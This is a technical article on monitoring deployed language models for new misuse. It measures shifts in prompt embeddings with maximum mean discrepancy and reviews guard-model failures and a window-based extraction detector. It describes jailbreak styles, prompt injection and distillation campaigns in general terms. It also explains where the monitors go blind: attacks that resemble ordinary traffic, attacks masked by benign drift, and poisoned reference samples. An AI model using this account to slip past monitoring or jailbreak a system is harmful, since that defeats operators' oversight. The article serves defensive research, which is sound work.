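# Detecting new kinds of language model misuse by measuring shifts in prompt embeddings

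## What the monitor is meant to catch

Embedding-shift monitoring is a proposed way to detect new kinds of misuse of a deployed language model. The company that runs the model turns each incoming prompt into a vector, groups the vectors into batches, and measures how far each batch lies from a stored sample of ordinary prompts. A large distance raises an alarm. The method is attractive because it needs no examples of the attack. Most filters learn from attacks that somebody has already found and labelled, but attackers keep inventing new styles.

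Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole proposal, on live traffic and with new styles of attack. In the closest work, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) searched traffic they had assembled from public datasets for attempts to copy a model.

### What an operator sees

The operator of a chatbot, or of a business application built on someone else's model, holds a record of every exchange. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, divides each step of this record into the prompt with its context, the model's response, and any later feedback from a user or software tool. The operator also has details such as the sender's account, payment method, IP address and time of request, but does not know what the sender wants the answer for. A monitor of prompt embeddings uses only the prompt, and perhaps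 the account name to sort prompts into groups.

One kind of misuse is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two ways of writing one by hand. The attacker can set the model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. The attacker can also look for inputs that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover, such as encoded text or a less common language. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds automated methods, in which a search algorithm or a second language model writes the prompt, and attacks that split a harmful request into mild-looking questions over several turns.

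Prompt injection hides an instruction in text that an application passes to its model. It works because the application joins untrusted text to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts the instruction in a web page, an email or a document. An alarm may then point to the victim's account, because that account delivered the attack.

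In model extraction, someone sends a model many prompts and uses its answers to train a copy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against the Gemini models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes activity that began in early July. Also in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory on Chinese developers copying American models. It names six companies and advises operators to look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviors.

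Extraction is the strongest reason to judge prompts in batches. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt it received that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The prompt is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the extraction campaign. A single successful jailbreak can be enough to cause harm, and the attacker may never need to repeat it, so a good result on extraction is only partial evidence that the monitor would catch jailbreaks.

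### Why a guard model can miss a new style

The usual defence is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to mark prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It can check the prompt before the main model receives it, or the response before the user does. Most benchmarks draw their test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts, so it is hard to judge from published scores how well a guard model handles attacks unlike its training examples.

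Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters. The study trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts. In the usual test, the AUC was 0.996, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had a 99.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out, the AUC fell to 0.912. The chance of ranking such a pair wrongly therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

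A plausible reason is that each dataset has recognizable formatting. Another classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a guard can score well by learning which datasets' formatting goes with malicious prompts. Fomin does not claim to have proved this, and removing the 14 features that looked most like such shortcuts barely changed the AUC.

The same study tested two guard models released by Meta. PromptGuard 2 flagged 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of benign prompts. LlamaGuard flagged 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, which Meta trained it to detect, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. It wrongly flagged 3.0% of benign prompts.

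A more direct test is to write new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten open guard models 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard-7B fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

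These gaps can partly reflect the share of benign prompts in each set. More than a third of the public prompts were benign, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores lower on the new set without getting any worse at spotting attacks. This seems to explain LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop from 51.1% to 24.8%, since it caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts over the whole test. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all harmful prompts, so its much lower score on the new ones does reflect worse detection. The new prompts were also few, and they came from the study itself, which may have favoured styles likely to succeed.

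Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that detectors can be confident that a new type of attack is harmless. The study set the thresholds of three released prompt injection detectors so that each flagged 1% of benign prompts on a clean benchmark, then kept those thresholds fixed while the type of attack changed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. On the attacks they missed, they gave an average probability of at least 0.99 that the input was harmless. Lowering the threshold somewhat would therefore catch few of these attacks, and sending borderline scores to a person for review would not catch them either. Biswas also cites work in which the miss rates of deployed filters rise over months as attacks evolve.

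This evidence all comes from publicly downloadable guards or from classifiers that Fomin trained for the study. These studies did not test the large providers' private classifiers, which may do better. But private classifiers face the same difficulty, because labels exist only for attacks that someone has noticed. NIST also warns that a guard that is itself a language model may fail in the same cases as the model it protects.

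### Describing ordinary traffic instead

An operator has few or no examples of a new attack but many ordinary prompts. Instead of using a guard model, the operator can therefore describe the ordinary prompts and raise an alarm when traffic departs from that description. Such a monitor, based on the design of Liu and colleagues, works in five broad steps.

1. Embed each prompt. An encoder model assigns it a vector, called its embedding, so that texts the encoder treats as similar lie close together. The encoder stays fixed, because vectors from two different encoders are not comparable.
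2. Collect a window, meaning a batch of prompts that the monitor judges together. The window can hold the traffic of one account, one session, a group of accounts or the whole service.
3. Measure the distance from the window to the reference sample, a store of past prompts that the operator takes to be benign. Liu and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two whole samples rather than scoring prompts one by one.
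4. Compare the distance with a threshold. Two batches of benign prompts are never identical, so the operator draws many pairs of batches from the reference sample and records how far apart they lie by chance. The threshold goes near the top of that range, for instance at the 95th percentile. No attack enters the calculation.
5. If the distance exceeds the threshold, alert a person or start a slower and stronger check.

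Step 4 flags a batch but does not identify the prompts that changed the distance, so someone still has to find them among a thousand or more.

The monitor works only if a new style of attack produces prompts in a part of embedding space that ordinary traffic doesn't occupy, or at least concentrates in one region more than ordinary traffic does. This seems plausible for some jailbreaks. A burst of encoded text, for example, should stand out on a service whose customers mostly write plain English. Role-play attacks are harder to detect because many harmless users also ask a model to play a character. The monitor measures only how far prompts depart from users' habits, so it can miss an attack that falls outside the model's safety training but resembles ordinary use.

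### Unusual, changed or harmful

Three questions are often confused here: whether a given prompt is unusual, whether the traffic as a whole has changed, and whether a change is harmful. The operator wants to know whether a change is harmful, but the mathematical methods only detect unusual prompts and changes in traffic.

A prompt can be unusual without being hostile. For example, someone who pastes in a medieval land charter has probably sent text unlike anything in the reference sample. Hostile prompts can also look ordinary. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a North Korean group that used Gemini to collect information on defence companies, their technical job roles and their salaries, in order to pose as recruiters. Real recruiters ask for the same information, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unlike the reference data a single input is, would have little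 basis for flagging the group's prompts.

Checking whether traffic has changed avoids part of this problem, because a batch of prompts can shift even when each prompt in it looks normal. Xie proposes a similar change in approach for deployed models in general, from judging single answers to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" But traffic also changes constantly for reasons unrelated to misuse, which is called benign drift. New groups of customers arrive, existing customers find new uses for the product, and model updates change what people ask. The distance between embeddings does not distinguish benign drift from an attack.

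Misuse and honest use can shift at the same time. When Anthropic released a new model during one extraction campaign, the company behind the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Honest customers probably also change what they send when a new model launches.

Harm can also occur without a change in the prompts. If an attack was already under way when the operator gathered the reference sample, that sample includes the attacker's prompts, and later prompts like them will look normal.

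An alarm from this kind of monitor is a reason to investigate, and the operator judges whether there is harm during that follow-up. Xie lists audits, human review, falling back to another system and suspending a feature among the possible responses. The operator can also use evidence that the embeddings leave out. Anthropic, for example, traced the campaigns it identified to particular companies mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

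### An invented service

Whether the monitor is practical depends on how common attacks are and how often its alarms are wrong. If a hypothetical service receives 10 million prompts a day and 1 in 10,000 is an attack, that is 1,000 attacks and 9,999,000 benign prompts a day. The attack rate is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate for any real service.

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases it flags, where a case can be a single prompt or a whole window. Suppose the service runs PromptGuard 2, all its attacks are jailbreaks, and the rates Fomin measured hold there. The guard would flag 485 of the 1,000 attacks and 0.4% of the benign prompts, which is about 40,000 a day. Roughly one flag in 83 would be a real attack.

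Suppose instead that a monitor groups the day's prompts into windows of 1,500 and wrongly flags 0.4% of benign windows. With about 6,700 windows a day, it would raise about 27 false alarms instead of 40,000. Those 27 windows still contain about 40,000 prompts, so grouping saves an analyst work only if they can dismiss a window without reading most of it. A false positive rate therefore means little without knowing whether it is per prompt or per window.

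The attack fraction, written ρ, is the share of prompts in a window that come from an attacker. Liu and colleagues treat a window under attack as a sample from the mixture $(1-\rho)P_b + \rho P_a$, where $P_b$ is the distribution of benign prompts and $P_a$ is the distribution of the attacker's prompts. In the invented service, ρ is 0.0001 across all traffic but 1 in the window of a single account that sends only attacks. The same attack can therefore make up almost none of a window or all of it, depending on how the operator divides the traffic.

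Benign drift can be much larger than the shift caused by an attack. If 2% of the service's traffic turns into homework questions when a school term begins, 200,000 prompts a day move to a new region of the embedding space, compared with 1,000 attacks.

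## Measuring the distance between two bodies of prompts

The monitor's central calculation compares the embeddings in the reference sample with those in a window and returns one number for how far apart the two sets are. Two sets of prompts can differ in their average, in their spread, or in some small region where only one set has a cluster. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can in principle detect all of these differences, while simpler distances miss some of them.

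### What a difference of averages misses

The simplest distance is the length of the difference between the window's average embedding and the reference sample's average embedding. It takes little compute and works when the window's prompts are all shifted in the same direction from the reference sample, but it misses any difference between two sets that have the same average.

Two samples can have the same average even when their prompts are spread differently. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show this. Suppose the reference sample has four prompts, at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the window has four, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the distance between them is zero, even though the window's prompts are clustered in a region where the reference sample has none. An extraction campaign that sends thousands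 of variations on one bland template could produce this pattern if the template lies near the middle of ordinary traffic.

One fix is to append the squares of the coordinates before averaging, so that each point (a, b) becomes (a, b, a², b²). The averages are then (0, 0, 4.5, 4.5) for the reference sample and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) for the window, which are about 5.7 apart. But two sets can have the same average and spread and still differ in shape, for instance in how many prompts lie very far from the average. Detecting such differences requires cubes, fourth powers and products of different coordinates. An embedding with 1,000 coordinates already has about 500,000 products of two coordinates, so listing every term would be impractical.

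Wang (2024), in *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm*, simulated changes that leave the average the same. In one, most points in ten-dimensional Gaussian data moved closer to the centre. In another, one-dimensional data changed from a Gaussian to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with the same variance. A statistic that compares averages (Hotelling's T²) and a likelihood-ratio statistic designed for Gaussian data could both fail to detect these changes within 50 observations. A statistic based on MMD detected them fairly quickly. The data were artificial and had at most ten dimensions, so the result shows that MMD can detect changes that other statistics can miss, but it is weak evidence about prompts.

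### From a kernel to a distance

MMD avoids the long list of products by using a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two embeddings. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Two identical embeddings score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. With σ = 1, two embeddings at distance 1 score 0.61, and two at distance 3 score 0.011.

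Every kernel of this type, called positive definite, equals an inner product of two longer vectors, $k(x,y)=\langle\phi(x),\phi(y)\rangle$. The vector $\phi(x)$ corresponds to the extended list (a, b, a², b²) above. For the Gaussian kernel this list is infinitely long, but a program never has to compute it because the kernel gives the inner product directly.

The kernel mean embedding of a distribution P is the average of these feature vectors, $\mu_P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\phi(x)]$. It represents a whole distribution of prompts as one point, and is distinct from the embeddings of the individual prompts. How much information about P it retains depends on the kernel (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016, *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*). With the linear kernel, which is the inner product of x and y, it retains only the ordinary average. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it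 also retains the averages of the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates.

MMD is the distance between two of these points:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert$$

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, start from a different definition and prove that it gives the same number. They define the distance as the largest difference between the average of f under P and its average under Q, where f can be any function in a class of smooth functions. The kernel determines the class, and f must have length at most 1 in the kernel's feature space. For any such f, the difference in averages equals $\langle f,\mu_P-\mu_Q\rangle$. This inner product is largest when f has length 1 and points in the same direction as $\mu_P-\mu_Q$, and it then equals the length of $\mu_P-\mu_Q$.

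Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives a form that a computer can evaluate:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x' are independent draws from P, and y and y' are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within the reference traffic to the average similarity within the window's traffic, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

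An operator has samples rather than distributions, so the averages run over the available prompts. With m reference prompts and n window prompts, the usual estimator is:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u=A_{\text{ref}}+A_{\text{win}}-2A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the average of k over all pairs of different reference prompts, $A_{\text{win}}$ is the same average for the window, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the average over the m × n pairs that take one prompt from each set.

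The first two averages leave out the similarity of each prompt with itself, which is always 1 and would inflate the result. This makes the estimator unbiased, so its average over repeated samples approaches the true value. It also allows a single estimate to be negative, even though the squared distance being estimated cannot be.

### The calculation by hand

The eight points above, with σ = 1, give the following.

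- Within the reference sample, neighbours such as (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a squared distance of 18, and opposite points have 36. The similarities are $e^{-9}$ and $e^{-18}$, so the average is about 0.0001.
- Within the window, the squared distances are 2 for the four neighbouring pairs and 4 for the two opposite pairs. The similarities are 0.368 and 0.135, and the average is 0.290.
- Between the sets, the point (1, 0) has squared distances of 4, 10, 10 and 16 to the four reference points. The average similarity is 0.0373, and by symmetry it is the same for the other window points.

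The estimate is therefore 0.0001 + 0.290 − 2 × 0.0373, or about 0.216. The difference of averages was exactly zero. Most of the 0.216 comes from the similarity among the window's own prompts, which resemble each other much more than they resemble the reference sample.

An estimate from real traffic also contains chance variation. According to Muandet and colleagues, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ regardless of the number of dimensions, although the constant in that rate can grow with it. They also cite studies in which kernel tests lost power, the chance of detecting a real difference, as the number of dimensions grew, which is a reason for caution with embeddings of several hundred coordinates.

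Gretton and colleagues give a threshold for the biased version of MMD, which includes each prompt's similarity with itself. The threshold holds for any distribution. For two samples of m prompts each and a kernel with a maximum of 1, it is $\sqrt{2/m}\,(1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)})$, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For 1,500 prompts and α = 0.05, it is about 0.13. They describe such thresholds as conservative, because they must hold for the worst possible distribution. The threshold from step 4 of the monitor fits the service's own traffic, so the monitor can detect smaller shifts with it.

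### Where the two sets differ

A single number does not tell an operator what changed. The function f that produces the largest difference in averages does, at least roughly. Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function, and up to a scaling factor it has a simple form:

$$w(t)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[k(y,t)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[k(x,t)]$$

At any location t in embedding space, the witness function w is the average similarity of t to the window minus its average similarity to the reference sample. It is positive where the window has more traffic than expected and negative where the window has less. In the example, w is about 0.60 at the centre (0, 0) and about −0.21 at the reference point (3, 0).

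Gretton and colleagues plot the witness function for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same average and variance. It changes sign several times because the Laplace distribution has more weight at the centre and in the tails, and the Gaussian has more in between.

An operator could compute w for each prompt in a flagged window and read the highest-scoring ones first. But a prompt's score depends on where its embedding lies, so a harmless prompt in the same region as the attack gets almost the same score.

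### What a distance of zero guarantees

Some kernels lose information about the distributions being compared. For example, Gretton and colleagues note that a degree-two polynomial kernel cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails. A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same kernel mean embedding. With a characteristic kernel, MMD is zero if and only if P and Q are equal. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic.

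A wave across embedding space, such as $\cos(\omega\cdot x)$, has an average height over a distribution, and the averages for all possible waves together determine the distribution completely. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD equals a weighted sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' wave averages. Every frequency has a positive weight, so the sum is zero only if all the averages agree, which means the distributions are identical. The weights fall steeply at high frequencies, so a difference in fine detail adds very little to the distance.

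This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it applies to complete distributions, and no test can guarantee detecting a difference from a fixed number of samples. Gretton and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to prompts. Suppose someone collects 2.25 million ordinary prompts and sends a window of 1,500, picking each at random from the whole collection, so repeats are possible. This traffic has a different distribution from ordinary traffic because it can only contain prompts from the collection. But about 60% of the time no prompt appears twice, and the window is then exactly like 1,500 new ordinary prompts, so neither MMD nor any other test could tell them apart.

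The second reason matters more for misuse. MMD compares distributions of embeddings, so no choice of kernel can recover information that the encoder discards. If two prompts have different purposes but the same embedding, replacing one with the other leaves the MMD unchanged. Prompts with nearly equal embeddings are almost as hard to separate. Suppose each attack prompt has a benign counterpart whose embedding is within distance ε, and these counterparts follow the benign distribution. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, the MMD between attack and benign traffic is at most ε/σ. Sometimes the text itself doesn't reveal the purpose, as with the North Korean group whose questions matched those of real recruiters.

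### Choosing the bandwidth

The guarantee holds for every positive bandwidth σ, but the number of prompts the monitor needs depends heavily on the bandwidth. In the worked example, σ = 0.1 makes even the closest prompts count as completely dissimilar, and the estimate is zero. With σ = 100, every pair has a similarity above 0.99, and the estimate is almost zero.

A very large bandwidth also brings back the original problem, because the kernel then measures little more than the averages. When σ is much larger than the distances between prompts, the squared MMD is approximately the squared difference of the two averages divided by σ². This probably explains why bandwidths of 10 and 100 times the usual choice gave shorter detection delays in Wang's simulations. The change in that experiment was a pure shift of the average, which suits a distance that measures only averages. The result therefore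 doesn't justify using such wide kernels in a monitor for unknown attacks.

The usual choice is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of points. Gretton and colleagues present it as a compromise between the two extremes but don't claim it is optimal. In the worked example, the median distance is about 3.16, which gives an estimate of −0.04. Four prompts per set are too few for a stable estimate at that bandwidth. With thousands of prompts at the same positions, the estimate would be near 0.16.

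Some evidence suggests that the heuristic is good enough. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compared six bandwidths on simulated data, in a related test that also accounts for other variables. The test was about as powerful with the median heuristic as with the best fixed bandwidth, and clearly less powerful with the smallest and largest, 0.1 and 10. The false alarm rate stayed close to its 5% target for all six, so a poor bandwidth caused missed detections rather than extra false alarms. In a toy experiment with 360 to 720 samples per set, *Asymptotically Optimal One- and Two-Sample Testing with Kernels* (2019) found that the choice of bandwidth mattered less as the samples grew. Many untuned bandwidths did at least as well as one tuned on part of the data, because tuning left fewer samples for the test.

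The median can still be a poor bandwidth for a particular attack. It reflects the typical distance between ordinary prompts, which on a general chatbot are usually about unrelated topics. A narrower kernel may better detect a tight cluster of near-identical attack prompts. Since the operator doesn't know the attack in advance, it makes sense to use several bandwidths at once. Liu and colleagues multiply the median distance between benign embeddings by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and average the four resulting kernels. The squared MMD under the averaged kernel is the average of the squared MMDs under the four kernels.

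Averaging can hide a strong signal at one bandwidth among weak ones at others. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes a method called MMDAgg, which instead runs a separate test for each kernel and reports a difference if any of them detects one, with cut-offs chosen to account for the multiple tests. MMDAgg and the median heuristic are still standard points of comparison, for example in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026). Another option is to train the kernel to separate the two samples, but *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) points out that this leaves fewer samples for the test.

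### Choosing the encoder

The encoder determines which differences between prompts affect the measured distance, so it may matter more than the kernel. In the most direct study of encoders for monitoring, *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) tested six ways of turning text into vectors on newsgroup posts, online comments and Amazon food reviews. For the posts and comments, they created drift by changing the share of texts from particular categories, such as science posts. For the reviews, they compared those from 2006 and 2007 with those from later years.

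They divided the embedding space of the baseline texts into ten clusters, calculated the shares of baseline and new texts in each, and compared the two sets of shares using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two histograms. This method is coarser than MMD because changes within a cluster don't affect the result.

| Representation | Sensitivity to drift |
|---|---|
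| Word2Vec, which gives each word a fixed vector | Consistently poor |
| TF-IDF, which counts words and weights them by rarity | Inconsistent |
| BERT, an early transformer language model | Inconsistent |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | Good |
| OpenAI's Ada-001 and Ada-002 | Good |

None of the three good encoders was consistently the best. When Gupta and colleagues kept only a random subset of each vector's coordinates, sensitivity stopped rising at around 256 coordinates, even for Ada-002, whose vectors have 1,536. An operator could therefore probably save computation by shortening the vectors, though the levelling off may partly reflect the fixed number of clusters.

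The study also reports on a real deployment that monitored searches on an online design platform. The monitor compared 1.3 million queries, one day at a time over two and a half months, with a baseline of 500,000 earlier queries. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of it came from a single cluster of queries that were gibberish or not in English. The drift was benign and resulted from a change in the company's own data pipeline.

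These results concern changes of topic, but a new jailbreak may change a request's style and not its topic. An encoder that places paraphrases close together, which is useful for search, may also place a harmful question close to its role-play version. Liu and colleagues found that the choice among five sentence encoders made little overall difference on extraction traffic, but this may not hold for jailbreaks. An operator could test an encoder by embedding known jailbreaks of several styles and measuring whether they are separated from ordinary prompts on the same topics.

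### Turning the distance into one between averages

The estimator compares every pair of prompts, so doubling the sample size quadruples the computation. A window and a reference batch of 1,500 prompts each require about 4.5 million kernel evaluations. If the reference sample has a million prompts instead, the last of the three averages alone requires 1.5 billion.

Random Fourier features reduce this cost by using the waves described earlier. Instead of all frequencies, the monitor draws r of them at random, with probabilities that match the kernel's weights. For a Gaussian kernel, each coordinate of the frequency vector ω comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, set out the derivation. The kernel equals the average of $\cos(\omega\cdot(x-y))$ over these random frequencies.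 Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, each cosine splits into a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y. Each prompt therefore gets its own finite vector:

$$z(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\big(\sin(\omega_1\cdot x),\cos(\omega_1\cdot x),\dots,\sin(\omega_r\cdot x),\cos(\omega_r\cdot x)\big)$$

The inner product of z(x) and z(y) approximates k(x, y), so MMD becomes an ordinary distance between two averaged vectors:

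$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\approx\left\lVert\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z(x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z(y_j)\right\rVert$$

This resembles the difference of averages that failed at the start, but the waves make it sensitive to the points' spread and shape. For the same eight points and the single frequency ω = (1, 0), the average of cos(ω·x) is 0.77 for the window and 0.005 for the reference sample, although their plain averages are identical.

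With 1,000 frequencies, the operator computes the reference average once and stores it as 2,000 numbers. Processing a window of 1,500 prompts then takes 1.5 million inner products, regardless of the size of the reference sample. Adding a prompt to the window's average takes a small, fixed amount of computation.

Other estimators also reduce the computation. Gretton and colleagues give one that uses each prompt only once, and Muandet and colleagues describe a compromise that computes the exact MMD within separate blocks of prompts and averages the results.

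| Method | Work for two samples of n prompts | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Grows with n² | None beyond chance variation |
| Separate blocks | Grows with $n^{1.5}$ | Ignores pairs from different blocks |
| Each prompt once | Grows with n | Much more chance variation |
| r random frequencies | Grows with n × r | Approximates the kernel |

With finitely many frequencies, the approximate kernel is no longer characteristic, because two different distributions can agree on all r waves. Using more frequencies reduces this problem but requires more computation. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that earlier theory mostly studied how well the features approximate the kernel and largely neglected how many features a test needs to keep its power.

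The exact calculation is already fast enough for separate windows. Liu and colleagues report that comparing a window with five reference batches took about 0.18 seconds. At that rate, the invented service's 6,700 windows a day would take about 20 minutes. The approximation matters when a monitor updates its distance after every prompt.

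## A direct test on windows of traffic

The June 2026 study by Liu and colleagues is the most direct test of the monitor so far. It applies MMD to whole windows of prompts and sets the threshold using only benign prompts. On public datasets, the method detected over 90% of model extraction attempts when the attacker supplied a tenth of the prompts in a window, and it flagged almost no benign windows. A later test on real chat logs gave much weaker results.

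### Why extraction suits a test on windows

An extraction attacker trains a copy of the model, called a student, and needs many prompts to teach it a skill it lacks. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained a small student that could solve 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. Its score rose by 7.5 percentage points after training on 1,000 prompts with their answers, by 10.4 points after 3,000 and by 15.9 points after 10,000. Another student, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and no more from 900, because it only had to learn the answer format. An attacker who only needs to teach the format could finish before sending enough prompts to fill a window.

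Extraction is hard to detect from individual prompts. Liu and colleagues tried two existing methods that score one prompt at a time. The methods had AUCs of 0.495 and 0.701 on extraction prompts, where guessing gives 0.5.

The study uses prompts from four published extraction attacks. It pairs each attacker's prompts with benign ones, usually from the dataset for the copied model's task. This gives 14 pairs.

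| Attack | Attacker's prompts | Benign prompts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Efficient-Med | Generated questions that explore medicine | Medical questions from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations | 1 |
| Model-Leeching | Questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, inside a template | Plain SQuAD questions | 1 |
| MeaeQ | Queries built from Wikipedia text | Hate speech data, news articles or film reviews | 4 |
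| BERT-API | Random words or real text from Wikipedia | Film reviews, sentence pairs, SQuAD questions or yes/no questions | 8 |

### The procedure

For each pair, Liu and colleagues embed every prompt with bge-small-en-v1.5, a compact sentence encoder, and scale each vector to length 1. They randomly split the benign prompts, using 80% as the reference sample and keeping the other 20% to measure false alarms.

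To set the threshold τ, they draw 1,000 pairs of 1,500-prompt batches from the reference sample and compute the squared MMD between the batches in each pair. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these 1,000 distances.

To test a new window T of 1,500 prompts, they draw 20 fresh batches $R_1,\dots,R_{20}$ from the reference sample and average the window's squared distances from them:

$$s(T)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{\ell=1}^{20}\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u(R_\ell,T)$$

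The detector flags the window if s(T) is greater than τ. Averaging prevents an unusual reference batch from deciding the result.

Because this calibration uses only benign prompts, it can show how often the detector raises false alarms but not what fraction of attacks it detects. To estimate recall, the operator needs examples of attacks, and a new kind of attack may be harder to detect than those examples.

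Each run tests 50 benign windows, 50 windows with only attack prompts, and 50 windows at each of four lower attack fractions. At an attack fraction of 5%, a window contains 75 attack prompts and 1,425 benign ones. The main results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

### Results beside six other detectors

Liu and colleagues compared MMD with six earlier detectors, which they adapted to use the same embeddings, windows and benign calibration. All figures are percentages of windows.

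| Method | Benign windows flagged | Recall at 5% attack | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
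| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

The six methods reduce a window to a number in different ways. PRADA uses the distances between neighbouring prompts, SEAT measures the share of prompt pairs that are very similar, and CAP measures how much of the embedding space the prompts cover. DATE, Mahalanobis and pseudo-energy score each prompt separately and average the scores. DATE uses a small language model trained to recognize normal text, while pseudo-energy uses distances to clusters of benign prompts.

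Such scores can rise or fall under attack. Extraction prompts, for example, may be more or less alike than ordinary prompts. When Liu and colleagues let four of the methods flag unusually low scores as well as high ones, average recall rose by 23 to 44 percentage points. Pseudo-energy flagged only high scores and missed every all-attack window in three of the 14 pairs. MMD avoids this problem because any sufficiently large difference from the reference sample increases the distance.

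Mahalanobis distance is the strongest alternative to MMD. It measures how far a prompt lies from the benign average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where benign prompts vary little. It detected more of the 5% attacks than MMD did, but wrongly flagged 14.2% of benign windows. In the invented service with about 6,700 windows a day, it would raise about 950 false alarms daily, compared with about 20 for MMD.

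Four of the 14 pairs produced about 70% of Mahalanobis distance's false alarms, so it was less uniformly unreliable than the averages suggest. On the medical pair, it flagged an average of 33.3% of benign windows, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points across the three runs. A detector that flagged every benign window in one run and none in the other two would produce the same figures. Its recall at a 5% attack fraction had the same average and standard deviation, so it was apparently not detecting the attack on this pair at all.

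On other pairs, Mahalanobis distance was clearly better than MMD. With news articles as the benign prompts, it detected 98.7% of the 5% attacks and flagged 0.7% of benign windows, while MMD detected 28.0% of the attacks and flagged no benign windows. An operator who finds Mahalanobis distance stable on the service's own traffic might therefore run both.

Comparing recall this way understates how well MMD does, because the methods have different false positive rates. MMD flagged far fewer benign windows than any of the others, and a looser threshold would raise its recall. A fairer test would set the thresholds so that every method flagged the same share of benign windows, and then compare recall.

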